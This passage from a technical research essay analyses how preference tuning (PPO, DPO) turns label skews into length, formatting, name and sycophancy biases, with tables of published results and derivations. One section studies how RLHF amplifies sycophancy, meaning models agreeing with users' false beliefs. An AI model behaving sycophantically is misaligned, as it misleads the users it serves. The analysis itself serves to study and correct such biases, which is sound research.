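Singhal and colleagues trained reward models on balanced versions of their three datasets, then used those reward models in PPO. The table gives the results before and after balancing. Accuracy is how often the reward model agreed with held-out labels, and lengths are in tokens.

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer answer wins, original labels | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
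| Reward–length correlation | 0.72 → −0.13 | 0.55 → −0.09 | 0.67 → 0.62 |
| Reward model accuracy | 61.5% → 52.6% | 70% → 61.9% | 80% → 73.1% |
| Answer length before PPO | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Answer length after PPO, original labels | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Answer length after PPO, balanced labels | no usable run | 148 | 82 |

The clearest result is on Stack, where PPO lengthened answers with the original labels and shortened them with balanced ones, so the lengthening came from the data. Simulated raters preferred the shorter answers to those from ordinary PPO 57% of the time. However, the starting model's answers were already close to the length limit, so they had more room to shrink than to grow.

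On RLCD, answers still grew after balancing, but the reward model also still gave longer answers higher scores, so this doesn't show that PPO lengthens answers by itself. To find out why the reward model still favoured length, Singhal and colleagues tracked how confidently their reward models ranked each training pair. The models ranked most pairs with almost no confidence, and their confident rankings usually favoured the longer answer, even when that was wrong. Singhal and colleagues suspect that a small number of easy pairs, in which length predicts the winner, have a disproportionate effect on training. RLCD's losing answers were also deliberately unhelpful, so the reward model may instead have learned to penalise some other sign of unhelpfulness that is common in short answers.

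On WebGPT, the balanced reward model was barely more accurate than chance. Balancing had removed the correlation with length, but the model had not learned enough else to be useful.

Kim and colleagues also reduced length by changing the data for a reward model. After PPO, their two policies wrote answers 46% and 48% shorter than the starting model's. But PPO with an ordinary reward model had left length almost unchanged, so there was no lengthening to explain. Their data probably did more than make the labels neutral on length. They started from pairs in which the longer answer had won, and kept rewrites that changed which answer the reward model scored higher once the lengths matched. The winning content therefore tended to come from the originally shorter answer. The experiment shows that changing the data can greatly shorten answers, but it doesn't show what neutral labels would do.

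These experiments used reward models and PPO. For DPO, the most direct evidence that the objective causes a length bias would be a run in which answers grew longer despite training on length-balanced pairs. Few published runs come close to this, and the closest is by Chen, Thirukovalluru and colleagues (2025), in *Atomic Consistency Preference Optimization for Long-Form Question Answering*. They wanted to make long answers more accurate, so they sampled 30 answers to each question and scored an answer higher when its sentences agreed with those in the other samples. They then trained with DPO, using high-scoring answers as the preferred ones and low-scoring answers as the rejected ones. In some runs they swapped a few of the rejected answers for longer or shorter ones, so that the average lengths of preferred and rejected answers nearly matched.

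After DPO training on pairs whose chosen answers were only 1% longer than the rejected ones, Llama-3 8B went from 121 to 140 factual claims per answer on the LongFact test. When the chosen answers were very slightly shorter, its count still rose to 128. Phi-3 Mini's count fell from 90 to 76, although its chosen answers were slightly longer. The number of claims is only a rough guide to length, and equal average lengths don't guarantee balanced labels. Still, if DPO lengthened answers regardless of the labels, both models should have produced more claims.

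The labels probably explain some of the difference. Phi-3's samples agreed with each other less often, so long answers lost more points for unsupported sentences.

### The mirror-image test

Reversal gives a sharper prediction. Suppose each pair contains a long and a short answer of equal quality. In one dataset the long answer wins with log-odds $s$, and in the other the short answer does. At the DPO optimum,

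$$\log\frac{\pi^*(\text{long})}{\pi^*(\text{short})} = \log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\text{long})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\text{short})} \pm \frac{s}{\beta},$$

with a plus sign for the first dataset and a minus sign for the second. The two policies should move equally far from the reference model in opposite directions. If they don't, something other than the direction of the labels is affecting length.

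Call the two measured shifts $\delta_{\text{long}}$ and $\delta_{\text{short}}$, with positive values meaning more long answers. They split into two parts:

$$\text{label effect} = \frac{\delta_{\text{long}}-\delta_{\text{short}}}{2}, \qquad \text{common push} = \frac{\delta_{\text{long}}+\delta_{\text{short}}}{2}.$$

If one policy shifts by +3 and the other by −1, the label effect is 2 and the common push towards length is 1. A loss with no length bias should give a common push of zero, provided the two datasets are otherwise equivalent.

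The results can mirror each other in log-odds but not in percentage points. If the reference model writes the long answer 90% of the time, a shift of 2 in log-odds raises that to 98.5%, while a shift of −2 lowers it to 55%. The second change is about four times as large in percentage points. Token counts cause a similar problem because an answer can grow by hundreds of tokens but can't shrink below zero, so ratios are usually a fairer comparison than differences.

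At the first DPO update, swapping the labels on the same pairs exactly reverses the gradient, because every margin is zero when training starts. Any asymmetry must therefore develop later. *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) predicts that when the shorter answer wins, training makes the longer answer less likely without necessarily making the shorter one more likely.

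In *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2024) took two subsets of 27,000 pairs each from UltraFeedback, a set of about 61,000 pairs with quality scores from GPT-4. The longer answer always won in one subset and the shorter answer in the other. They trained the same 13-billion-parameter model, Tulu 2, with DPO on each subset and on the full set.

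| Training pairs | Average of five benchmarks | Following instructions (IFEval) | School mathematics (GSM8K) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 49.69 | 37.17 | 40.56 |
| Longer answer always chosen | 50.99 | 37.89 | 41.24 |
| Shorter answer always chosen | 40.59 | 6.00 | 34.50 |
| Full set | 51.97 | 43.76 | 42.61 |

Lu and colleagues also tracked the average margin on a shared test set during training. Training on the long-chosen pairs produced much the same curve as training on the full set, but the margin collapsed when the model was trained on the short-chosen pairs. They attribute this to the DPO loss, which they argue overestimates the reward of long chosen answers and underestimates that of short ones.

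The margins are weak evidence for this because both models were tested on the same pairs. The chosen answer in such data tends to be longer, so learning to prefer long answers raises a model's average margin and learning to prefer short ones lowers it. The two curves would therefore separate even if the loss treated long and short answers alike. A fairer test would score each model on pairs with the same skew as its training data, or use paired versions like those of Cai and colleagues.

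The benchmark scores changed unevenly: one model's rose by 1.3 points and the other's fell by 9.1. But these scores measure accuracy, and a training loss with no length preference need not change accuracy by equal and opposite amounts. Some IFEval prompts require long answers, such as more than 400 words, so brevity alone would lower the score somewhat. The mirror-image test requires the lengths of both models' answers, which Lu and colleagues did not report.

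The subsets may also have differed in quality. Lu and colleagues selected them by length alone, without matching the prompts or GPT-4's scores. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) finds that DPO's performance depends mainly on the quality of the chosen answers and less on the quality of the rejected ones. If the short chosen answers were less thorough than the long ones, the model trained on them would do worse under any loss.

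Quality probably can't explain the whole collapse, though. When Lu and colleagues trained on the same short-chosen pairs with a length-corrected loss, the average score was 49.73, almost the same as the starting model's. The pairs were therefore usable, and the damage came from combining them with the standard DPO loss. Lu and colleagues list only one random seed for the main runs, but chance is an unlikely explanation for a ten-point gap. In a related experiment on another model, their averages for three seeds differed by only 0.2 points. So the split shows an asymmetry in how badly training can damage a model, but it doesn't show that DPO lengthens answers.

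Chen and colleagues ran a reversal with better-matched data as a side experiment. They trained Phi-3 Mini to prefer either the longest or the shortest of its sampled answers over a randomly selected one. The starting model made 88.4 claims per answer when writing short biographies. Training it to prefer the longest answers raised this by 10%, to 97.6, while training it to prefer the shortest cut it by 88%, to 10.6. The share of claims that were correct hardly changed, so the model trained for brevity doesn't seem to have broken down as Tulu 2 did.

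This asymmetry favours shorter answers, the opposite of what a loss that lengthens answers would produce. The test isn't cleanly symmetrical either, because the shortest answer may have differed more from a random one than the longest did, and the starting model may already have been stating most of what it could about each person. Together, these experiments show that reversed labels can have very unequal effects, but not that there is a consistent push towards length.

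### A planted preference for names

Nobody knows the true size of the bias in real raters' labels, so Ferrara and colleagues built a dataset in which they chose the size themselves. They took 7,177 pairs from UltraFeedback and signed most of the answers with names that discrimination research associates with women or men, and with Black or white people. Some pairs were two copies of one answer under different names. In others, the answers also differed in quality, so a bias toward a name could conflict with choosing the better answer.

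Sixty simulated raters then judged the pairs, with four raters judging each pair. Each rater's choice depended on GPT-4's quality scores plus a personal bias. On average, the raters favoured women's names and Black-coded names by about 1.0 in log-odds each, enough to choose the favoured name about 73% of the time when everything else was equal. The raters mostly agreed about gender, but a third of them tended to favour white-coded names.

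The researchers also fine-tuned the starting model on answers with randomly assigned names, so that it had almost no preference before DPO. They ran DPO with $\beta = 0.1$ and three seeds for each model.

| Model | Attribute | Probability before DPO | Probability after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | Woman's name | 0.498 | 0.964 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | Black-coded name | 0.517 | 0.991 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Woman's name | 0.465 | 0.967 |
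| Llama 3.1 8B | Black-coded name | 0.521 | 0.986 |

This is strong evidence that DPO can amplify a modest skew into a near-certainty. The starting model was almost evenly split and the researchers wrote the bias into the labels, so the labels determined the direction of the change. DPO has no obvious bias towards women's names, and it wouldn't need one to produce this result. A matching run with unbiased raters would test this by showing whether the names stay evenly split.

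The closed-form optimum predicts an even larger change. With a bias of 1.0 and a beta of 0.1, the log-odds should move by 1.0/0.1 = 10, but the smaller model's log-odds of choosing a woman's name moved by about 3.3 in 1,000 training steps. The size of the change therefore also depends on the amount of training.

The size of the skew also didn't predict which preference would grow more. On pairs that differed only in the name, disagreement among raters reduced the log-odds for Black-coded names to 0.70, compared with 0.95 for women's names, yet the preference for Black-coded names grew more. Most Black-coded names took two or three tokens, while nearly all the white-coded names took one, and the researchers couldn't remove this difference. It might matter for a loss that sums log-probabilities over tokens, but the experiment doesn't test this.

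A stronger planting experiment would vary the size of the bias and plot the response. Ferrara and colleagues ran a similar experiment in a follow-up that started from the biased small model. They included each pair of names in both orders and added a fixed offset to the margin in the loss. The resulting loss has the same optimum as training on labels with a bias of that size. To reverse the preference for women's names, they aimed for shifts of 3.4, 4.4 and 5.1 in log-odds and got 2.2, 3.1 and 3.8. The shifts increased almost linearly with the targets, and they attribute the shortfall to limited training.

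The researchers also avoided overstating the habit by reading the probability of each name directly from the model instead of counting names in sampled answers. The starting model gave Black-coded names a probability of about 0.52, but with common sampling settings it signed 79% of its answers with one. These settings favour likely tokens and can turn a small lead for a few names into a large majority. Counting signatures would therefore have shown a strong bias before preference tuning began.

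### Subset size, linked attributes and seeds

Changing the labels by selecting pairs usually makes the dataset smaller. Lu and colleagues' full set is more than twice the size of either subset, so its higher score could come from having more data. A random subset of the same size as the selected one is a better comparison. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) uses this control in a different type of experiment, comparing 25,000 pairs selected by a score with 25,000 drawn at random from the same pool of 740,000.

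Balancing can change how difficult the data is to judge, even if the dataset stays the same size. For example, a short answer may beat a much longer one mainly when the longer one contains an obvious mistake. These pairs would be easier to judge, and balancing would increase their share of the data. Researchers can check for this by comparing quality scores, or rates of agreement between raters, before and after balancing.

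Balancing one attribute can also leave a linked one skewed. Cai and colleagues blanked out the prompt or replaced it with an unrelated one, and reward models still made the same choice in over 85% of pairs. The models were relying largely on features of the answers, and length is only one of these.

Such links can undermine a correction, as Ferrara and colleagues found when they adjusted the DPO loss for the raters' gender bias but not their racial bias. The preference for Black-coded names remained at 0.986, and the correction removed only 28% of the shift towards women's names, compared with 89% when it covered both attributes. The researchers changed the loss rather than the labels, and they ran the gender-only version with one seed, but balancing the labels on one attribute could fail in the same way. The audit is therefore worth repeating for other attributes after balancing.

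Random variation between runs is a particular problem for balanced labels, because the result of interest may be no change at all. With three seeds, the 95% confidence interval extends about 2.5 standard deviations either side of the mean. In the MultiPref runs of Ferrara and colleagues, that was enough to establish that the smaller model's responses got longer, by 96 tokens plus or minus about 4. But the rise in Markdown was 3.5 percentage points plus or minus 5.3, so the true effect could be zero or more than twice the measured one. A balanced run with that much uncertainty could not rule out a sizeable quirk.

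## Why balanced labels can still give skewed behaviour

A model trained on balanced labels can still favour the attribute that researchers balanced. Two explanations are simpler than a bias in the loss. The model may have favoured the attribute before tuning and continued to do so (inheritance), or the labels may still lean slightly one way and training may have amplified the lean. The closed-form optimum predicts both effects, even though it treats every attribute alike.

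### Keeping the reference model's habit

Suppose a reference model writes 70% of its answers as lists and the rest as paragraphs, and raters choose each format half the time. Bradley–Terry then gives the two formats equal rewards, and the odds of a list at the optimum are

$$\frac{\pi^*(\text{list})}{\pi^*(\text{paragraph})} = \frac{0.7}{0.3}\times e^{0/\beta} = \frac{0.7}{0.3}.$$

The tuned model still writes lists 70% of the time, whatever the value of $\beta$. *Potential emergence in LLM agents* (2026) derives the same result for any group of responses with equal rewards.

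Balanced labels therefore mean that raters are indifferent between the formats, not that they want an even mix, which they can't express by comparing two answers. To bring the rate of lists down to 50%, the labels would have to favour lists slightly less often than not. At $\beta = 0.1$, a win rate of 48% for lists would be enough. Ferrara and colleagues face the same choice with their corrected loss, which removes the bias that raters share. Their policy keeps the reference model's rate by default, and developers who want a different rate have to set a target.

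A habit the model had before preference tuning is easy to mistake for a quirk caused by the training objective, because it persists when the labels are neutral and may disappear under a loss that ignores the reference model. Subtracting the reference model's rate of the behaviour from the tuned model's rate avoids this mistake, because tuning has not changed the rate of an inherited habit and the difference is therefore about zero.

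The balance also has to hold for each kind of prompt. Suppose lists win 60% of comparisons on how-to questions and 40% on personal ones, and the two kinds are equally common. An audit of the whole dataset would find no skew. But at $\beta = 0.1$ the optimal policy writes lists 99% of the time on how-to questions and 4% on personal ones, so the overall rate of lists falls from 70% to 52%.

### Magnifying a small lean

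Now suppose lists win 55% of comparisons on every kind of prompt. As in the example of short and long answers, dividing the log-odds of 0.20 by $\beta = 0.1$ gives 2.0. A model that began by using lists half the time ends up using them 88% of the time, and one that began at 70% ends at 95%.

Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, write the two-response optimum as

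$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, p^{1/\beta},$$

where $p$ is the share of raters who prefer $y$. They put the usual values of $\beta$ between 0.01 and 0.1, which raises the raters' shares to the 10th or even the 100th power. With raters split 80:20 and $\beta = 0.1$, a model that began evenly split would give the majority's answer 99.9999% of the time.

| Lists win | Start at 50%, β = 1 | Start at 50%, β = 0.1 | Start at 70%, β = 1 | Start at 70%, β = 0.1 |
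|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | 45% | 12% | 66% | 24% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 70% | 70% |
| 51% | 51% | 60% | 71% | 78% |
| 55% | 55% | 88% | 74% | 95% |

Even a chance imbalance in the labels can skew behaviour. If researchers label 1,000 pairs at random, the share of wins for lists will typically miss 50% by about 1.6 percentage points. At $\beta = 0.1$, an imbalance of that size moves a model that used lists half the time to using them 65% or 35% of the time. A single run on random labels could therefore produce a sizeable preference for or against lists that a second random draw would reverse. Including each pair twice, with each answer winning once, removes this risk.

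A minority of the labels can also skew behaviour. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk describe a case where a fifth of the judgments come from raters whose working conditions shift their choices by 15 percentage points. The overall win rate moves only from 50% to 53%, which corresponds to a reward gap of 0.12. At $\beta = 0.1$, that gap multiplies the odds by 3.3, so a habit the model showed half the time rises to 77%. These figures are illustrative, and nobody has measured the size of this effect in a real system.

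The amount of amplification in RLHF depends on the scale of the reward model as well as on $\beta$. As *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) points out, multiplying every reward by $c$ has the same effect as dividing $\beta$ by $c$. At $\beta = 0.1$, a reward model that doubles every reward gap would turn the 55:45 split into 98:2. Two teams with the same labels and the same $\beta$ could therefore get different amounts of amplification if their reward models use different scales.

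All these figures describe the optimum, but training may stop before reaching it, as happened when Ferrara and colleagues planted a preference for names.

### What to blame for amplification

A two-by-two comparison shows how the labels and the objective jointly produce a skew. With an even starting habit, balanced labels and $\beta = 1$ give 50%. Skewing the labels to 55:45 raises this to 55%, while lowering $\beta$ to 0.1 with balanced labels leaves it at 50%. Doing both gives 88%. Of that 38-point rise, 5 points come from the labels alone, none from $\beta$ alone, and 33 from their interaction. The interaction remains in log-odds, where it accounts for 1.8 of the total rise of 2.0.

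Amplification therefore counts as data-driven, although raising $\beta$ would also remove most of it. The objective controls how far the model's behaviour shifts in the direction set by the labels, whereas a biased loss would shift it in a particular direction regardless of the labels.

Researchers who blame the objective disagree about which part of it is responsible. Slocum and colleagues blame the KL penalty, while *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) blames the goal of maximising average reward and treats the penalty as a counterweight. Both views are compatible with the same formula and differ mainly in the policy they use for comparison. Without the penalty, the optimal policy would always write the answer with the higher reward, even if raters preferred it by only 51 to 49, so adding the penalty preserves variety. Slocum and colleagues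 instead compare ordinary tuning with a policy that gives each answer as often as raters prefer it, and by that standard tuning exaggerates the majority preference.

They also show how to adjust inheritance and amplification separately. The KL penalty combines a reward for entropy, which measures how widely the policy spreads its probability, with a penalty for writing text that the reference model finds unlikely. Giving the entropy part its own weight $\alpha$, and leaving $\beta$ on the other part, changes the optimum to

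$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\beta/\alpha}\, p^{1/\alpha}.$$

The exponent $\beta/\alpha$ controls how much of the old habit survives, and $1/\alpha$ controls how much tuning amplifies any imbalance in the labels. Ordinary tuning sets $\alpha = \beta$, so the habit survives in full at any $\beta$. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$, balanced labels would reduce a 70% habit to 52%, and labels split 55:45 would reduce it to 57%.

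Whether amplification is a fault depends on why the raters disagree. If 45% of them made a mistake, favouring the majority corrects it, but if they have different tastes, favouring the majority nearly eliminates what the minority wanted. Slocum and colleagues note that raters disagree on 37% of comparisons in the HH data, and that much of this disagreement is probably noise.

### Preference collapse

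Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, argue that inheritance is itself a bias in the objective. They assume a perfect reward model, which captures exactly what share of people prefer each response, and set $\beta = 1$ so that nothing is amplified. For two responses, the tuned policy's share for $y_1$ is

$$\frac{p_{\text{ref}}\; p_{\text{reward}}}{p_{\text{ref}}\; p_{\text{reward}} + (1-p_{\text{ref}})(1-p_{\text{reward}})},$$

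where $p_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model's share for $y_1$ and $p_{\text{reward}}$ is the raters' share. The result matches the raters only if the reference model was evenly split. If 70% of raters prefer $y_1$ but the reference model gives it a share of 1%, the tuned model gives it about 2%.

Xiao and colleagues use the term "preference collapse" for the extreme form of this bias, in which the tuned policy's share approaches 0% or 100% as the reference model's share does, and some people's preferences stop counting. They show that replacing the KL penalty with other measures of distance from the reference model doesn't remove the bias. Stopping training early reduces it, but the training still moves the policy toward the same biased target.

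At a small $\beta$, the raters' majority preference can outweigh the reference model instead. In the same example, $\beta = 0.1$ would give $y_1$ a share of 98%, so the result would barely reflect the 30% of raters who preferred the other response. A collapsed preference can therefore come from either the reference model or the raters' majority, and changing $\beta$ helps to show which.

To check whether reference models are this lopsided, Xiao and colleagues generated two responses to each prompt and compared their probabilities under Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B, two older open models. The reference models' shares were mostly close to 0 or 1, while the reward models' shares were more evenly spread. The researchers suspect that response length causes this, because a response's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities and generally shrinks with each added token.

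That explanation weakens the evidence for collapse. A particular long answer may be a thousand times less likely than a particular short one, but there are far more possible long answers. The model could still write long answers half the time, or take each side of an issue equally often. Tuning carries over the total probability of all the responses with an attribute, and comparing two individual responses doesn't measure that total.

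Xiao and colleagues replace the KL penalty with $-\log \pi(y\mid x)$, whose average is the entropy. The optimal policy then gives each response a probability proportional to $e^{r(x,y)}$, which reproduces the raters' shares under Bradley–Terry. This is the case $\alpha = 1$, $\beta = 0$ in the formula of Slocum and colleagues. Xiao and colleagues prove that no other penalty does this, except those that only add terms with no effect on the optimum. They want the policy to match the raters only on questions without a single correct answer, since a model shouldn't get arithmetic wrong as often as its raters do.

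Removing the reference model also makes the output less fluent, because nearly all possible strings of tokens are meaningless and the reward model was never trained to rule them out. Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is to a language model, and it is usually low for fluent text. With the new penalty, OPT-1.3B reached a perplexity of 2,344, compared with about 7 after ordinary RLHF. Xiao and colleagues therefore use the entropy term only where the reference model's probability is above a threshold and keep the KL penalty elsewhere.

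This compromise brought Llama-2-7B closer to its reward model's preferences. At $\beta = 1$, the divergence between the two fell from 2.23 to 1.57. But the average answer grew from 108 to 254 tokens, and entropy fell from 1.05 to 0.79, although the change was meant to preserve variety. Each extra token lowers a response's probability, which raises $-\log\pi$, so the objective may have rewarded length directly. If so, correcting an inherited bias introduced a new one that came from the objective, but confirming this would require a run with length-balanced labels.

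### Sycophancy as a covariance

Real responses differ in many ways at once, so a habit depends on the rewards of all the responses that show it. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out this dependence for sycophancy, which they define as agreeing with a user's false belief. Let $A(y)$ be 1 if a response agrees with the user and 0 if it corrects them. At the optimum, tuning changes the rate of agreement by

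$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[A] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[A] = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\!\big(A,\; e^{r/\beta}\big).$$

(Their paper uses $\beta$ for the inverse of this quantity.) The covariance is positive when two quantities tend to be high together. Agreement therefore rises exactly when the reference model's agreeing answers have a higher average weight $e^{r/\beta}$ than its correcting ones. Writing $q$ for the reference model's rate of agreement, and $m_1$ and $m_0$ for the average weights of agreeing and correcting answers, the change equals

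$$\frac{q(1-q)\,(m_1 - m_0)}{Z(x)}.$$

The factor $q(1-q)$ is close to zero if the reference model almost always or almost never corrects the user. A model that is confident of the right answer whatever the user believes is therefore largely protected from this skew, unless the rewards for agreement are extreme.

When $\beta$ is large, $e^{r/\beta}$ is approximately $1 + r/\beta$, and the condition becomes simpler. Agreement rises if agreeing answers have a higher average reward than correcting ones, and Shapira and colleagues call the difference the mean reward gap:

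$$\Delta^{\text{mean}} = \mathbb{E}[r \mid \text{agrees}] - \mathbb{E}[r \mid \text{corrects}].$$

At a small $\beta$, a few answers with very high rewards can matter more than the average reward. Suppose every agreeing answer has a reward of 1, while 99% of corrections have a reward of 0 and the other 1% have a reward of 3. The mean reward is 0.97 higher for agreement than for corrections. Starting from an even split, agreement rises to 70% at $\beta = 1$, but at $\beta = 0.1$ it falls almost to zero, because nearly all the probability moves to the rare corrections with a reward of 3. Shrinking $\beta$ can therefore reverse a habit even when the labels and the form of the loss stay the same.

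The theorem applies to any habit that researchers can measure, including length. If preferences are weak and the pairs resemble the reference model's own answers, the average difference in length between chosen and rejected answers is approximately the covariance between length and reward. This gives a rough forecast from the audit alone:

$$\text{change in average length} \approx \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(\text{length}, r)}{\beta} \approx \frac{\text{average chosen length} - \text{average rejected length}}{\beta}.$$

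In the HH data used by Park and colleagues, the difference was 3.9 tokens and answers averaged just under 80, so the forecast is 39 extra tokens at $\beta = 0.1$ and 78 at $\beta = 0.05$. For the Reddit summaries, which averaged about 37 tokens, the forecast is 27 extra tokens at $\beta = 0.1$. When $\beta$ is this small, the approximation is reliable only if lengths follow a bell curve and reward rises steadily with length, and real lengths are less regular. Still, even if the loss had no length bias, amplification could account for a change about as large as the doubling that Park and colleagues saw.

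### From labels to the reward gap

The mean reward gap depends on what raters chose when one answer agreed with the user and the other corrected them. Shapira and colleagues summarise these choices in a mixed-pair bias statistic, which under Bradley–Terry is

$$B(x) = \mathbb{E}_{y_1\,\text{agrees},\;y_0\,\text{corrects}}\left[\log\frac{P(y_1 \succ y_0)}{1-P(y_1 \succ y_0)}\right].$$

$B(x)$ is the average log-odds that the agreeing answer wins, over pairs drawn from the reference model. If Bradley–Terry describes the raters correctly, $B(x)$ equals the mean reward gap. If it doesn't, the two can even have opposite signs, as in a four-answer example from Shapira and colleagues where $B$ is 0.32 and the gap is −0.07. They prove that a positive $B$ still guarantees a positive gap if $B$ is large enough compared with the reward model's average error on mixed pairs.

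Labels can be balanced when you count wins but skewed when you average log-odds. Suppose a reference model agrees with the user half the time. Nine in ten of its agreeing answers beat a correction 44.6% of the time, and the remaining tenth are charming enough to win 99% of the time. Agreement wins half of all comparisons, so a simple audit would call the labels balanced. But $B$, the average log-odds, is 0.26, because log-odds give extreme win rates more weight. Even at $\beta = 1$, the optimal policy agrees with the user 91% of the time, mostly by writing the charming answers.

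Conversely, Shapira and colleagues prove that agreeing answers can win the great majority of comparisons and still have a lower average reward, if a few of them lose badly enough.

### Why covering both sides doesn't help

A developer might try to prevent sycophancy by collecting prompts from people on both sides of each issue. Suppose half the users say taxes should rise, half say they should fall, and raters prefer the answer that agrees with the user 60% of the time. Answers for and against higher taxes then win equally often, so an audit by political position shows no skew. But a reward model can still predict the labels better using whether the answer agrees with the prompt.

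At $\beta = 0.1$, a policy that started evenly split would end up agreeing with 98% of users. Its answers would still be evenly divided between the two positions overall, so counting positions in its output would not reveal the problem either. To balance these labels, the developer would have to make agreement and disagreement win equally often for each group of users.

Raters may favour agreement because it seems kinder or more supportive, even if they don't share the user's belief. Or they may share the belief and reward an answer for agreeing with them. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that this second effect is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers, and that using separate raters would weaken it. They haven't tested this, but a simple experiment would be to have both prompt writers and separate raters label the same answers, then compare $B$ between the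 two sets of labels.

### Measuring the reward for agreement

Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models favour agreement. They took questions from the question-answering tests TriviaQA, TruthfulQA and AQuA and added pressure from the user, who either suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's first answer and asked whether it was sure. For each prompt, they generated 64 responses under an instruction to support the user and 64 under an instruction to be accurate, then scored all 128 with publicly available reward models trained on human comparisons.

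The reward favoured correction on most prompts, but agreeing responses had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of them. This share was similar for three reward models of about 0.4, 3 and 7 billion parameters, and slightly higher when the user challenged the first answer. Whether tuning makes a model more sycophantic overall depends on how many prompts favour agreement, how large the score gaps are, and how often the reference model already agrees.

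The two instructions may have changed more than agreement. Supportive responses could be more encouraging or confident, and the researchers didn't control for length or sentiment. Some of the measured gap may therefore be a preference for style. Rewriting answers to change only their agreement could test this.

Next they tested whether the gap predicts what happens under optimisation. They used best-of-$N$ selection, in which a model writes $N$ answers and a reward model picks the highest-scoring one. This needs no training, and it has its own version of the covariance theorem. If $U(y)$ is the share of the reference model's answers that score no higher than $y$, selection changes the rate of agreement by

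$$N\,\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\!\big(A,\; U^{N-1}\big).$$

A larger $N$ gives more weight to answers near the top of the ranking, much as a smaller $\beta$ does. Shapira and colleagues divided the prompts by whether the average score had favoured agreement or correction, then sampled new answers from a different model, a fine-tuned Llama 3. As $N$ grew, the selected answers became more sycophantic on the prompts where the average score had favoured agreement and less sycophantic on the others.

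This confirms that the gap carries over from one model's answers to another's. It is a less demanding test of the theory than it seems, because the same reward model measured the gap and selected the answers. A version of the Llama model trained with PPO was also more sycophantic than the model it started from, as the theory allows, but this compares only one pair of models.

None of these experiments tests the link between the labels and the reward. Shapira and colleagues didn't measure $B$ from human choices, and their theorems assume unlimited comparisons, a reward model that can represent any scoring of the answers, and a policy that reaches the exact optimum. Under those assumptions, a reward gap has to come from the raters. A real reward model learns from limited data and can inherit preferences from its base model. Christian and colleagues found that identical labels produced different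 values on different base models. The preference for agreement on 30–40% of prompts could therefore come partly from the base models. Retraining the reward models on labels with $B$ set to zero would show how much of it came from the raters.

Shapira and colleagues also derive the smallest correction that stops tuning from increasing sycophancy. It subtracts a penalty $\lambda$ from the reward of each agreeing answer, where

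$$\lambda = \max\!\Big(0,\; \beta \log\frac{m_1}{m_0}\Big).$$

Where tuning would raise agreement, this penalty keeps it at exactly the reference model's rate, so any sycophancy the model had before tuning remains. The penalty also requires a reliable way to detect agreement during training, and Shapira and colleagues haven't yet tested the penalty on a model.

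## Deriving the length effect of the DPO loss

Inheritance and amplification work the same way for length as for any other attribute. If DPO also has its own length bias, it must come from a part of the loss that depends on the number of tokens. Two papers from 2024 claim to have found such a part. To check their claims, we need to write out the gradient of the loss token by token. The gradient gives the direction in which training moves the model's parameters.

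### The gradient, one token at a time

A response's log-probability is a sum over its tokens, so its implicit reward is a sum too. Write the log-ratio of token $t$ as

$$s_t(y) = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t\mid x, y_{<t})},$$

where $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens before it. If the chosen response has $T_w$ tokens and the rejected one has $T_l$, the margin is

$$m_\theta = \beta\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T_w} s_t(y_w) - \sum_{t=1}^{T_l} s_t(y_l)\right].$$

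The loss for one pair is $-\log\sigma(m_\theta)$, and its derivative with respect to the margin is $-\sigma(-m_\theta)$. The reference model's probabilities are constants, so the chain rule gives

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L} = -\,\beta\,\sigma(-m_\theta)\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T_w}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_{w,t}\mid x,y_{w,<t}) - \sum_{t=1}^{T_l}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_{l,t}\mid x,y_{l,<t})\right].$$

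Training moves against the gradient, so each token of the chosen response adds a term that raises its own probability, and each token of the rejected response adds a term that lowers its own. The factor in front, $\beta\,\sigma(-m_\theta)$, weights the pair. *Autoregressive Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) points out that DPO places the sum over tokens inside the log-sigmoid, as if every response had a length of one. All the tokens in a pair therefore share this weight.

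Length can enter this formula through the number of terms in the brackets and through the weight. The brackets contain one upward term for each of the $T_w$ tokens in the chosen answer and one downward term for each of the $T_l$ tokens in the rejected answer. The weight depends on the margin, which is also a sum over tokens. At the start of training, every margin is zero, so every pair has the same weight, $\beta/2$, and length matters only through the number of terms.

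How much the gradient grows with answer length depends on how closely the token gradients align. If they all point the same way, the gradient of a 200-token answer is twice as large as that of a 100-token answer. If they point in unrelated directions, it is only about 1.4 times as large, because the sum then grows with the square root of the number of tokens.

Late tokens also tend to add less than early ones. A model computes a raw score, called a logit, for each possible next token and converts the scores into probabilities. Raising a token's logit raises its log-probability at a rate of $1-p$, where $p$ is its current probability, so a token at 0.9 gets a much weaker push than one at 0.3. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Earlier Tokens Contribute More*, found that models grow more confident as a response goes on, with probabilities reaching about 0.9 at late positions. When they compared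 three open models with their DPO-trained versions, the predictions had changed most at early positions.

### Do longer chosen answers dominate the gradient?

Lu and colleagues argue that the reward of long chosen answers is overestimated because the margin is a sum, and a longer answer adds more terms to it. Pairs with a long chosen answer then contribute more to the gradient, they argue, so the model learns mostly from long chosen answers.

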